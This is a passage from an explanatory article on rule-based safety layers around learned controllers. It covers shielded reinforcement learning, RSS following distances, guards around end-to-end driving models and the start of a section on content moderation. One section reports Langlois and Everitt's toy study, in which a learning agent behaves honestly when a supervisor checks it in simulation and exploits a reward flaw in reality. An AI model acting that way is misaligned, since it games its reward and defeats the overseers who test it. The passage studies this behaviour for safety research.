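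The map is the other weak point. In one trial, the planner was told to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard produced no restriction and the robot explored freely. Once a person appeared on the map, the second model wrote a formula that stopped the robot from approaching. If the mapping software had missed the person, no such formula would have protected them. The formulas also describe places and actions but not speed or braking distance, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical. A robot with RoboGuard would still need a lower layer to make sure it can stop.

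## Training a policy with the rule layer in place

Engineers can add a rule layer to a policy during or after training. Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, so on a physical machine the layer may be all that prevents a crash. But the layer also changes what the policy learns, because some rewards result from actions the policy did not choose.

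### Which action gets the credit

In this version of the cart example, the cart is moving in cell 3, with a wall in cell 5, and earns 5 points for stopping in cell 4. The policy proposes "go", but the shield brakes instead, and the cart stops in cell 4. The training software then has to record which action earned the points. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to do this. The table applies them to the cart, with a penalty of 2 points per intervention where the method uses one.

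| What the software credits | Recorded for "go" | Recorded for "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 5 | Nothing |
| The proposed action, minus a penalty | 3 | Nothing |
| The executed action | Nothing | 5 |
| Both, with the penalty on the proposal | 3 | 5 |

If the software assigns the reward to the proposed action, the policy learns that proposing "go" makes the cart stop safely, which is true while the shield is on. Assigning the reward to the executed action records the cart's behavior correctly, but "go" never gets a low score, so the policy may keep proposing it. If the software penalizes the policy for proposing "go", that action scores lower than "brake" once the policy has a record of both.

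Which action to credit also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the policy's own recent choices, so an action substituted by the shield can distort their estimates, whereas off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions the policy did not choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect crediting the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and crediting the executed action to suit off-policy ones. The advice from Könighofer and colleagues to tie the reward to the shield's action fits off-policy learning better.

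Penalties improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, but they can also make training worse. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. Every learner with penalties settled on a longer route than necessary. The only learner to find the best route had no penalty and gave the shield three ranked actions.

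Phan and colleagues compared two of these methods on a simulated pendulum. One replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup controller's action and trained on the replacement. The other trained on the rejected action with a penalty and ended the run safely. After a million training steps, the team tested each policy from 1,000 starting positions and stopped a run as soon as the policy proposed an unrecoverable action. The policies trained on replacements proposed one in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with the penalty never proposed one in 500 steps.

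The result was the same for an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm, so a mismatch between algorithm and credit can't be the whole explanation. But Phan and colleagues tested each policy without the backup. The backup would have kept the pendulum safe in both cases, and they did not measure how well each policy would have performed with it.

### When a shielded learner converges

A learner converges if its estimates settle as training continues. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not prevent convergence, because the shield and the environment together behave like another environment. On the shielded track, for example, "go" from cell 3 leads to a stop in cell 4. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind therefore also converges in the shielded one.

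The convergence argument requires the environment and shield together to behave the same way throughout training. The shield may pick replacement actions at random, but only with fixed probabilities. The learner also needs to see any memory the shield keeps. The water-tank shield, for example, tracks how long ago the valve moved. Without that information, a learner would find that the same command at the same water level sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing a shield's risk threshold as the policy improves, which may help exploration, but the convergence argument doesn't cover training while the threshold is changing.

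Training can converge to a poor policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained with an ideal filter loses no performance in the long run. An ideal filter lets every safe action through unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The best safe policy is still available to the learner, because the filter never changes its actions. No filtered policy can beat it, because every action that leaves the filter is safe. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, must therefore earn exactly as much as the best safe policy.

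The first half of this argument fails if the shield is overcautious. Suppose the track is dry but the shield assumes there may be oil on it. The shield makes the cart brake in cell 2, so the cart stops in cell 3, can't move on, and never earns the 5 points in cell 4, however long it trains. The proof also assumes that every training run starts in a safe state and that the world doesn't change. Many algorithms that train large neural networks have no convergence guarantee even without a shield, so they have no guarantee to preserve when one is added.

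### Faster and slower learning

Shielding speeds up learning most when an unshielded policy would spend much of its training on failures. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks. In the first, the car earned more for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, so seeking reward often took it towards the wall. The more reliable of their two filters made learning substantially faster and raised the final score. In the second task, the car drove to a goal, and the direct route was often clear of obstacles, so the filter made little difference to how fast it learned. Both filters were partly learned, using neural networks trained to recognise danger and recover from it.

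A stricter shield can be worse for learning than a looser one. In Könighofer and colleagues' windy delivery task, the drone learned faster and collected more reward with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% than with no shield. The zero-risk shield, which forced the drone to fly around the building, did not have this advantage. A shield can also keep a policy away from dangerous states that would have helped it learn its task.

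A safety filter can reduce the number of training steps a policy needs but still increase the total computing time. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. With a filter that planned ahead and starting positions that the filter had checked, the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200 out of 250. But with all the training changes on, each step took about five times as long, so reaching that score would have taken roughly twice as much computing time. In a slower, more realistic simulation, unfiltered training steps were only 13% faster than filtered ones. The filter's added computing time therefore matters less when experience takes longer to collect, and least on a physical robot.

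### What happens when the layer comes off

Suppose the cart's software credits rewards to the action the policy proposed, even when the shield replaced it. The finished policy proposes "go" in cell 3 because doing so during training always left the cart stopped where it earns points. If an engineer removes the shield, the same proposal sends the cart into the wall.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested for this by flying their trained policies with and without the filter. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 safe starting positions. The score measures how closely the drone follows its path, with up to 1 point per step and 250 in total. During filtered training, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and they varied the penalty's weight.

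| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best score under the filter could barely fly the course without it. Nobody could have predicted this from the filtered scores, which differ by only a few per cent. A tenfold increase in the penalty removed most of the dependence on the filter and lowered the filtered score by less than 2%. However, at a penalty weight of 10, the unfiltered scores had a standard deviation of 50, compared with 14 under the filter, so some flights still went badly.

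The score measures path-following, not safety. Every version broke the constraints once the filter was removed, including the two whose scores held up, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. The violation counts are not crash rates, and even a drone that followed the path perfectly would have left the permitted area, which was 5% smaller than the figure of eight. The experiment is still good evidence that a policy can come to depend on a filter.

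The table also shows the opposite problem, since the policy trained without a filter lost about 10% of its score when the team added one. Such a policy may keep issuing commands that exceed a limit absent from its training, and the filter's repeated corrections then make the flight jerky.

There is less evidence about layers that engineers alter but do not remove. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed one setting between training and testing so that the filter took two of the policy's future commands into account instead of one, which made flights smoother. A change to the replacement action could matter much more. If an update made the shield reverse the cart instead of braking, a policy that proposes "go" in order to stop would no longer reach its goal.

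*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car, and the filter made fewer corrections as learning progressed. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the car would drive without the filter. A policy can follow a safe route almost all the time and still have learned nothing useful about the few states where the filter intervenes.

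### Optimising towards what the rules leave open

A policy can also learn to avoid interventions without becoming safer. Suppose a delivery robot with Nav2's cap of 0.4 metres per second near pedestrians loses 1 point per second, and passing a pedestrian takes 2 metres of driving. If the robot passes 40 centimetres from her, the cap applies and it loses 5 points. If it passes at 51 centimetres, just outside the capped zone, it can drive at 1.5 metres per second and loses 1.3 points. Staying much farther away takes a second longer and loses 2.3 points, so the reward favours passing at 51 centimetres.

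Training will favour passing people at a distance of 51 centimetres and at full speed. The rule's writer wanted the robot to slow down near people, but it now passes them 11 centimetres further away at nearly four times the speed. An intervention penalty can't correct this because the rule layer doesn't intervene. The engineer has to change the rule, perhaps by making the speed limit rise gradually with distance, or add pedestrian safety to the reward.

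How far a learner adapts to its overseer depends partly on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a small test in which a policy chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the policy acts for real, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the policy loses 3 points.

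Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and every algorithm reached the same policy each time:

- Q-learning values each future state by the best action available there, even if the supervisor would block that action. It chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. A variant of another algorithm, Sarsa, that ignored the supervisor's changes did the same.
- A version of Sarsa that values future states by what actually happens there learned that the real task ends badly. It retreated to the simulation and exploited the flaw for 1 point.
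- An evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. It earned the full 3 points.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here even though it gets less reward, because the supervisor can learn from Q-learning's failed attempts that the reward is flawed. With only three states and an easily fooled supervisor, the test shows that this behaviour can emerge from ordinary reward maximisation, but not how often it does in larger systems.

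The proof that Q-learning ignores interventions assumes that the software records the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the algorithm treats interventions as part of its environment and learns to work around them. The proof also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so it doesn't directly apply to a strict shield, which never allows some actions.

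### Retraining on rejected proposals

A rejected proposal is a useful training example because it marks a state where the policy was about to make a mistake. While the backup controller drives, Phan and colleagues' software keeps querying the neural controller for actions. It simulates each proposed action for one step, attaches a large penalty if the result is unrecoverable, and trains the neural controller on that example. The software never trains on the backup's actions, since the neural controller might then imitate the backup's cautious driving.

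The rover's initial training had already penalised unrecoverable actions, but its neural controller still proposed them in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it did so in only 8 runs, and the rover reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped much less. The artificial pancreas's controller, which had been deliberately under-trained, stopped proposing unrecoverable doses in all test runs after only 61 updates.

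These tests used the same obstacle field and patient model as the retraining, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to new conditions. The method also trains the policy only on proposals that the layer rejects. It would not correct the delivery robot's habit of passing pedestrians at 51 centimetres, because the layer allows it, and could strengthen that habit by penalising the alternatives that trigger the rule.

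### Layer on, layer off, or on with penalties

Leaving the layer off during training is reasonable if training takes place entirely in simulation and the reward penalises broken constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' best policy trained without the filter scored 210.3 when they added the filter afterwards, close to the 214.1 of the best policy trained with it. On a physical drone the corresponding scores were 312 and 316 out of 375. The unfiltered policy broke constraints in 67% of its simulated training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the filtered ones. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but would rule out training this way on a real machine.

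Training with the layer on and no penalty makes sense if the same layer will stay on for as long as the policy is in use. Oh and colleagues' theorem describes this case, and the policy doesn't have to learn what the layer already handles. This approach is a poor choice if the layer might fail or if engineers expect to revise its rules.

For most physical systems, training with the rule layer on and penalizing interventions is the safer default. The drone results suggest choosing the penalty weight by testing the policy in simulation with the layer off, because the weight that gave the best score with the layer on left the policy almost unable to function without it. Engineers who later revise the rules should also test the old policy with the new layer before deployment.

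## Safety rules for learned driving systems

A car in the middle lane of a motorway with traffic on every side cannot rule out a crash, whatever it does, because any nearby car could swerve into it. A shield that allowed for anything other drivers might do would keep the car parked. Rules for driving therefore have to assume some limit on how badly other people drive.

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Since no car can avoid every accident, they aimed for a car that never causes one.

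They also wanted to show this without relying on test mileage. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. The team estimated that showing a car is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles, and the company would have to start again after changing one line of planning code. RSS limits how a car may respond to danger but not how it plans, so engineers can put the rules around a learned policy and keep them when the policy changes.

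### How far behind the next car

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), one behind the other, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. RSS gives the smallest gap from which the rear car can still stop without hitting it:

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*<sub>accel</sub>ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*<sub>accel</sub>)²/2*a*<sub>rear</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*a*<sub>front</sub>

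Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at *a*<sub>accel</sub> until it responds, then brakes at only *a*<sub>rear</sub>, while the front car brakes at *a*<sub>front</sub>. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

In our example the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The table shows the result for two assumptions about the rear car's braking.

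| Term | What it measures | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ | Distance covered before responding, at the original speed | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| ½*a*<sub>accel</sub>ρ² | Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*<sub>accel</sub>)²/2*a*<sub>rear</sub> | Rear car's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
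| −*v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*a*<sub>front</sub> | Distance the front car covers before it stops | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| *d*<sub>min</sub> | Required gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Assuming harder braking cuts the required gap by almost half, from 40 metres to 22. At 40 metres the rear car is two seconds behind, as driving instructors recommend, and at 22 metres it is just over one second behind. The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake as hard as the rule assumes. If it follows at 22 metres and manages only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, in the worst case it hits the stationary front car at about 12 metres per second.

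The front car's braking rate is also an assumption. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, gives 8 m/s² as a rule of thumb from German driving schools but says modern cars can reach 12. To allow for 12, our rear car would need a gap of 49 metres instead of 40. Raising the assumed rate without limit would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

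Intel's suggested starting values include a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². For our two cars, these values give a gap of 66 metres, or more than three seconds of driving. Intel warns that a car this defensive may be unable to take part in dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may assume about one another. Mobileye suggests that one country might choose larger gaps and another smoother traffic.

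A single set of values can't suit every road. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², and the required gap in our example grows from 40 metres to about 55. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many other influences, including puddles, worn brakes, tyre pressure and bends, where steering uses some of the grip available for braking. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own values and its own proof. Each proof holds only if the car has correctly identified the current category.

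Koopman and colleagues also found a case where the formula is wrong. The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car brakes harder, as the original proof assumes. If the front car can brake only at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the rear car needs so much less distance to stop that the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the front car starts braking half a second earlier, and the rear car gains 1.9 metres on it before their speeds match. If the gap is smaller than that, the cars collide, even though their calculated stopping points are well apart. The corrected rule requires the rear car to stay behind the front car throughout.

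### The other rules and what the proof covers

Under the remaining rules, a car must not cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, must be careful where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule on cutting in uses a safe sideways distance, which the car calculates much like the following distance. Under RSS, two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines the response. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise, so when one drifts towards the other, both must stop moving sideways. A car following another in the same lane is always too close sideways, so it must brake when the gap ahead becomes unsafe.

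The assumptions about sideways movement have to be optimistic for cars to pass each other at all. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. Intel assumes that a driver accelerates sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s² for two seconds and then corrects at 0.8 m/s², which uses up exactly that half metre, although cars can swerve much harder.

Under RSS, right of way affects what a car may expect of others, but it never entitles the car to hit them. If another vehicle is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a car with a green light must still brake if it has enough distance. It must also brake for a pedestrian who steps out against the lights, but if the pedestrian is too close for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible for the collision.

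When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS prescribes a "proper response". For following distance, the car may drive in any way during the response time that does not exceed the assumed acceleration. It must then brake at the assumed braking rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Mobileye's public summary gives a stricter rule, under which the car brakes as soon as the gap is too small.

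The proof for following another car works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. A collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe. By the definition of a safe distance, a car that responds properly from that moment either stops in time or gets back to a safe distance. It is then in the same situation as at the start, so the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur.

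Each car can apply the rules to one neighbour at a time and obey the strictest resulting limit. This is possible only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, for example, the car might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

The proof shows that a single car following RSS will not run into the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. If all road users follow RSS and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions. The proof does not rule out a carelessly driven car hitting one that follows the rules, and it assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the perception system misses the car ahead, nothing guarantees that even the first rule will hold.

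### A guard around a trained driving model

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) put a guard made of hand-written rules around TFv6, a learned driving model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. The model outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. At every step, the guard computes five limits from the scene and moves the model's output to the nearest allowed command.

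The guard uses radar data and three outputs that the model already produces: its detected objects, its overhead map of the surroundings and its planned path. Four of the five limits apply to throttle and brake, and they cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth restricts steering more tightly as speed increases, so that the car doesn't lose grip in a turn.

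The obstacle rule uses a variant of the RSS distance that leaves out acceleration during the response. With the values in our example, it would require 35 metres instead of 40. The rule applies only to obstacles close to the planned path, because covering everything ahead would make the car brake for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. If the model plans to drive around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower zone so that it doesn't block the manoeuvre.

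The red-light rule converts the distance to the stop line into a limit on the throttle and brake command. Suppose a car is 20 metres from the line and travelling at 15 metres per second, and the guard's calculation uses a braking rate of 4 m/s². The highest speed from which the car could stop in time is √(2 × 4 × 20), or 12.6 metres per second. The guard subtracts the car's actual speed from this figure and divides the result by a scaling constant. With a constant of 6, the limit is about −0.4, which means at least 40% braking. If the model outputs 0.6 throttle with slight left steering, the guard replaces the throttle with 40% braking and leaves the steering unchanged.

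The guard contains no learned component, but it relies on the model to detect the things its rules apply to. If the model overlooks a red light, the guard cannot apply its red-light rule. The exception is a radar check that responds to any solid object on the planned path, whether or not the model recognises it. In one test, the model accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the vehicle.

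#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar hazards

The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in the model's training and the other changes them. The team ran every route three times. The Driving Score measures progress along the route, reduced for each infraction, and the Success Rate is the share of routes completed without infractions. The harmonic mean of the two is closer to the lower one.

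| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving Score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success Rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 15% improvement in Success Rate. This is a relative increase on the unfamiliar routes, where the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points. The abstract also reports a reduction in collisions of "up to 53%", which refers to collisions with pedestrians. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, which in 300 runs would be a drop from 19 to 9. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles only from 4.7% to 3.3%.

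But the guard also made the car drive more slowly. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the share that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios that the model already handled well, the guard lowered the Success Rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Such losses are to be expected when a layer can only remove options from a policy that seldom needs correcting.

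Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also report that the harmonic mean fell by 9.8% from familiar to unfamiliar routes with the guard, compared with 18.4% without it. About a quarter of that improvement comes from the guarded car scoring lower than the unguarded one on familiar routes. The team ran the guarded version itself but took the unguarded scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so small differences, such as the half-point gain in Driving Score, may not be due to the guard. The gain in Success Rate is much larger and matches the fall in collisions.

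The guard can't plan a way out of a dangerous position. In one run the model steered into the oncoming lane, the rules allowed no way forward, and the guard kept the car stopped until the run timed out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop differently from a collision. That is reasonable for a car waiting at a junction, but on a real road, stopping in the path of oncoming traffic could cause a crash.

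*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) adds a recovery planner that generates and revises new trajectories when a rule-based verifier rejects all the original ones. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (October 2026) varies how cautious a filter is, because a safety monitor can misestimate danger outside the conditions it was built for.

### Refining the plan or replacing the planner

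A layer that also improves the learned plan can avoid some of the guard's stalling. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CLRE, that searches for better versions of the path a learned planner proposes. The search rewards progress along the route and penalises closeness to other road users. A separate test then rejects any version that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of where the planner predicts another road user will be. CLRE follows the best version that passes, and a radar check limits the car's speed.

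On 220 Bench2Drive routes with a planner called VAD, CLRE raised the Driving Score from 42.3 to 55.9 and reduced collisions by 17%, from 117 to 97. The cars also drove farther with CLRE, because VAD alone often got stuck, so collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62.

Collision counts can be misleading because, as Hu, Wang and colleagues point out, a stalled car may never reach the hazard. In CLRE's ablation tests, which were run on 36 routes with one part of the system removed at a time, removing the reward for progress reduced collisions the most, from 10 to 2, and lowered the rate per kilometre from 3.18 to 0.79. But the cars then finished 15 routes instead of 22. Dividing by distance doesn't correct for stalling if the dangerous part of the route comes after where the car stopped.

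Removing the 5-centimetre test gives clearer evidence, because the cars drove almost exactly as far as before. Collisions rose from 10 to 17, so the test was preventing crashes that the search's penalties did not. The guard around TFv6 also slowed its car down, so stalling may explain some of the reduction in collisions. It can't explain the higher Success Rate, since a stalled car does not complete its route.

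CLRE's test checks only the most likely prediction for each road user. When the team required every prediction with at least a 10% probability to be safe, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. Choosing braking rates for RSS involves the same trade-off. If no path passes, the backup follows the centre of the route at the car's current speed and relies on the radar check to slow the car, so the backup is much weaker than a verified backup controller. CLRE adds about 100 milliseconds per step to the planner's 132, which is too slow for the simulator's 20 steps a second. The team has tested CLRE only in simulation.

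A more radical approach keeps the learned perception but replaces the learned planner with explicit algorithms. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests sixteen textbook planners using the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best one searches for a path the car can physically drive, then optimises the car's motion along that path. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

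UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of 436 scenarios. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route from the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not establish whether planning or perception caused the collisions. The textbook planner did best against obstacles it could represent explicitly. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner.

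The planner with an explicit collision check had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn. The check can't help if the forecast puts the other car in the wrong place. The gains were largest when the two planners drove at similar speeds, so general caution does not explain them.

The comparison does not show that textbook planners generally beat learned ones. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. Look's results from another benchmark, nuPlan, support combining the two approaches. On nuPlan's hard scenarios with reactive traffic, a learned planner scored 69.2 alone and 82.0 with rule-based refinement, although the planners had perfect information about surrounding objects.

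### What companies say they run

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and a separate layer in the car that verifies them. The main model can pass information between its parts in a learned form that people can't read, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features, which make the checks possible. If a network produced only steering commands, a checker would have much less information to use.

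Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system". It checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is therefore at least partly learned, although people wrote the laws and the limits follow from physics. A braking limit can be a formula like the RSS distance, but deciding whether a trajectory risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do. Waymo's descriptions do not specify which checks are hand-written and which are learned.

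NVIDIA sells carmakers a design in which an end-to-end learned system runs alongside a "parallel classical safety stack" that duplicates sensing, planning and execution. Kani describes its use in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. NVIDIA assigns the core driving to the learned system and says the classical one adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". eeNews Europe reports the same design for a planned driverless S-Class.

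A parallel system can catch errors, such as a missed pedestrian, that a checker would share if it used the learned model's perception. It also needs a rule for which system to follow when the two disagree, and NVIDIA's account does not include one. Kani cites the CLA's award as the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety testing programme. That award also reflects how well the car protects people in a crash, so it is weak evidence of the classical system's contribution.

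Mobileye is the most open about its rules, since anyone can read the RSS formulas and check the proofs. Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Mobileye's then owner Intel, reported in 2019 that RSS was running in the company's test fleet of fully automated vehicles. Mobileye lists a Chinese industry standard that bases its minimum distances and proper responses on RSS. The formulas do not show how a particular car sets the parameters or how often the rules override its planner.

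### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In the strictest sense, an end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies pursuing this approach, and reports that they believe such systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. If they are right, a newcomer with enough data and a good enough model might not need Waymo's fifteen years of engineering.

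One argument for end-to-end learning is that hand-written interfaces can leave out useful information. If an engineer gives a planner only boxes, lanes and traffic lights, it can't take account of a driver's hesitant glance. In a simpler example from Look's experiment, the textbook planner left the route in turns more often than UniAD's own planner did, because it relied on an explicit map of the drivable area that often omitted the road it was meant to take.

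Waymo accepts much of this. It has moved from many specialised models to a few large ones, and says this lets data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". But it objects to running such a model without an independent check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't refresh its answer the way a chatbot can. He also said that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates at.

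Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. As Axios points out, the safety standards it wants regulators and rivals to adopt would favour a company with long experience and a large record of driverless miles. Waymo's complaint about black boxes also partly applies to its own safety layer, since a checker that uses learned components is harder to inspect than a formula. Waymo argues for lidar and detailed maps alongside a validation layer, but a car could have either without the other.

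Driving systems can, at least to some extent, combine end-to-end learning with explicit rules. Waymo trains its model end to end and checks the result, and the guard around TFv6 did not change the model's weights. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that practical systems will probably need run-time limits, and that engineers can add these without giving up end-to-end learning. It also notes that most public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving consists of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

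It is still disputed whether a learned driver can become so reliable that an independent layer causes more trouble than it prevents. The guard's results suggest that this depends on how often the policy needs correction, since the same rules improved its driving on unfamiliar routes and made it slightly worse on familiar ones. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles can't settle the question, because they reflect the combined performance of the model, sensors, maps and validation layer. Better evidence would come from taking the moments when the layer intervened, replaying them in simulation without it, and counting how many end in a crash.

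## Filters on what users and language models write

Filters on text combine hand-written rules with learned classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as spam or harassment. The classifiers are needed because no formula separates an insult from a joke between friends, whereas a rule layer in a car can calculate a braking limit from distance and speed. On a social platform, people write the messages, and the classifier is the learned policy because it proposes what to do with each one. A chatbot has a second learned policy, the language model that writes the replies.

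### One message through a moderation pipeline

Suppose someone with a two-day-old account posts "Free tickets!! Just send me a g1ft c@rd code" in a forum for concert-goers and attaches a photo of two tickets. The table shows how a typical pipeline would process this post.

| Step | What happens to the post | What sets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up | "g1ft c@rd" becomes "gift card" | Hand-written substitutions |
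| Word and pattern lists | "Gift card code" is on a list of phrases common in scams, so the software flags the post | A hand-written list |
| File matching | The photo matches no known banned image | A list of files and a hand-set threshold |
| Learned classifier | The model gives the post a fraud score of 0.72 out of 1 | Training |
| Combination rule | The rule holds flagged posts that score above 0.6 and come from accounts less than a week old | Hand-written thresholds, applied to a learned score |
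| Human review | A moderator recognises the scam and removes the post | The moderator's judgement |

Cleaning up text before checking it lets one list entry cover many spellings. *FLAME* (2025) describes a filter for language models that reduces each word to its basic form, so that "ticket" also covers "tickets", and then looks for banned sequences of up to three words. Building the filter takes a few hours on one ordinary processor. People choose the banned topics, but the list is only partly hand-written because software extracts the sequences from sample messages written by a language model. Clean-up can also introduce errors. Software that turns every "1" into "i" would change "11 pm" to "ii pm", so it is worth keeping the original text for later steps.

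Patterns are best at checking the form of a text. On r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer community on Reddit, every title must end with a question mark. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) shows how moderators can enforce this with the pattern `\?$`, where `\?` matches a question mark and `$` matches the end of the text. A language model could also check this, but it would cost more and might occasionally get it wrong.

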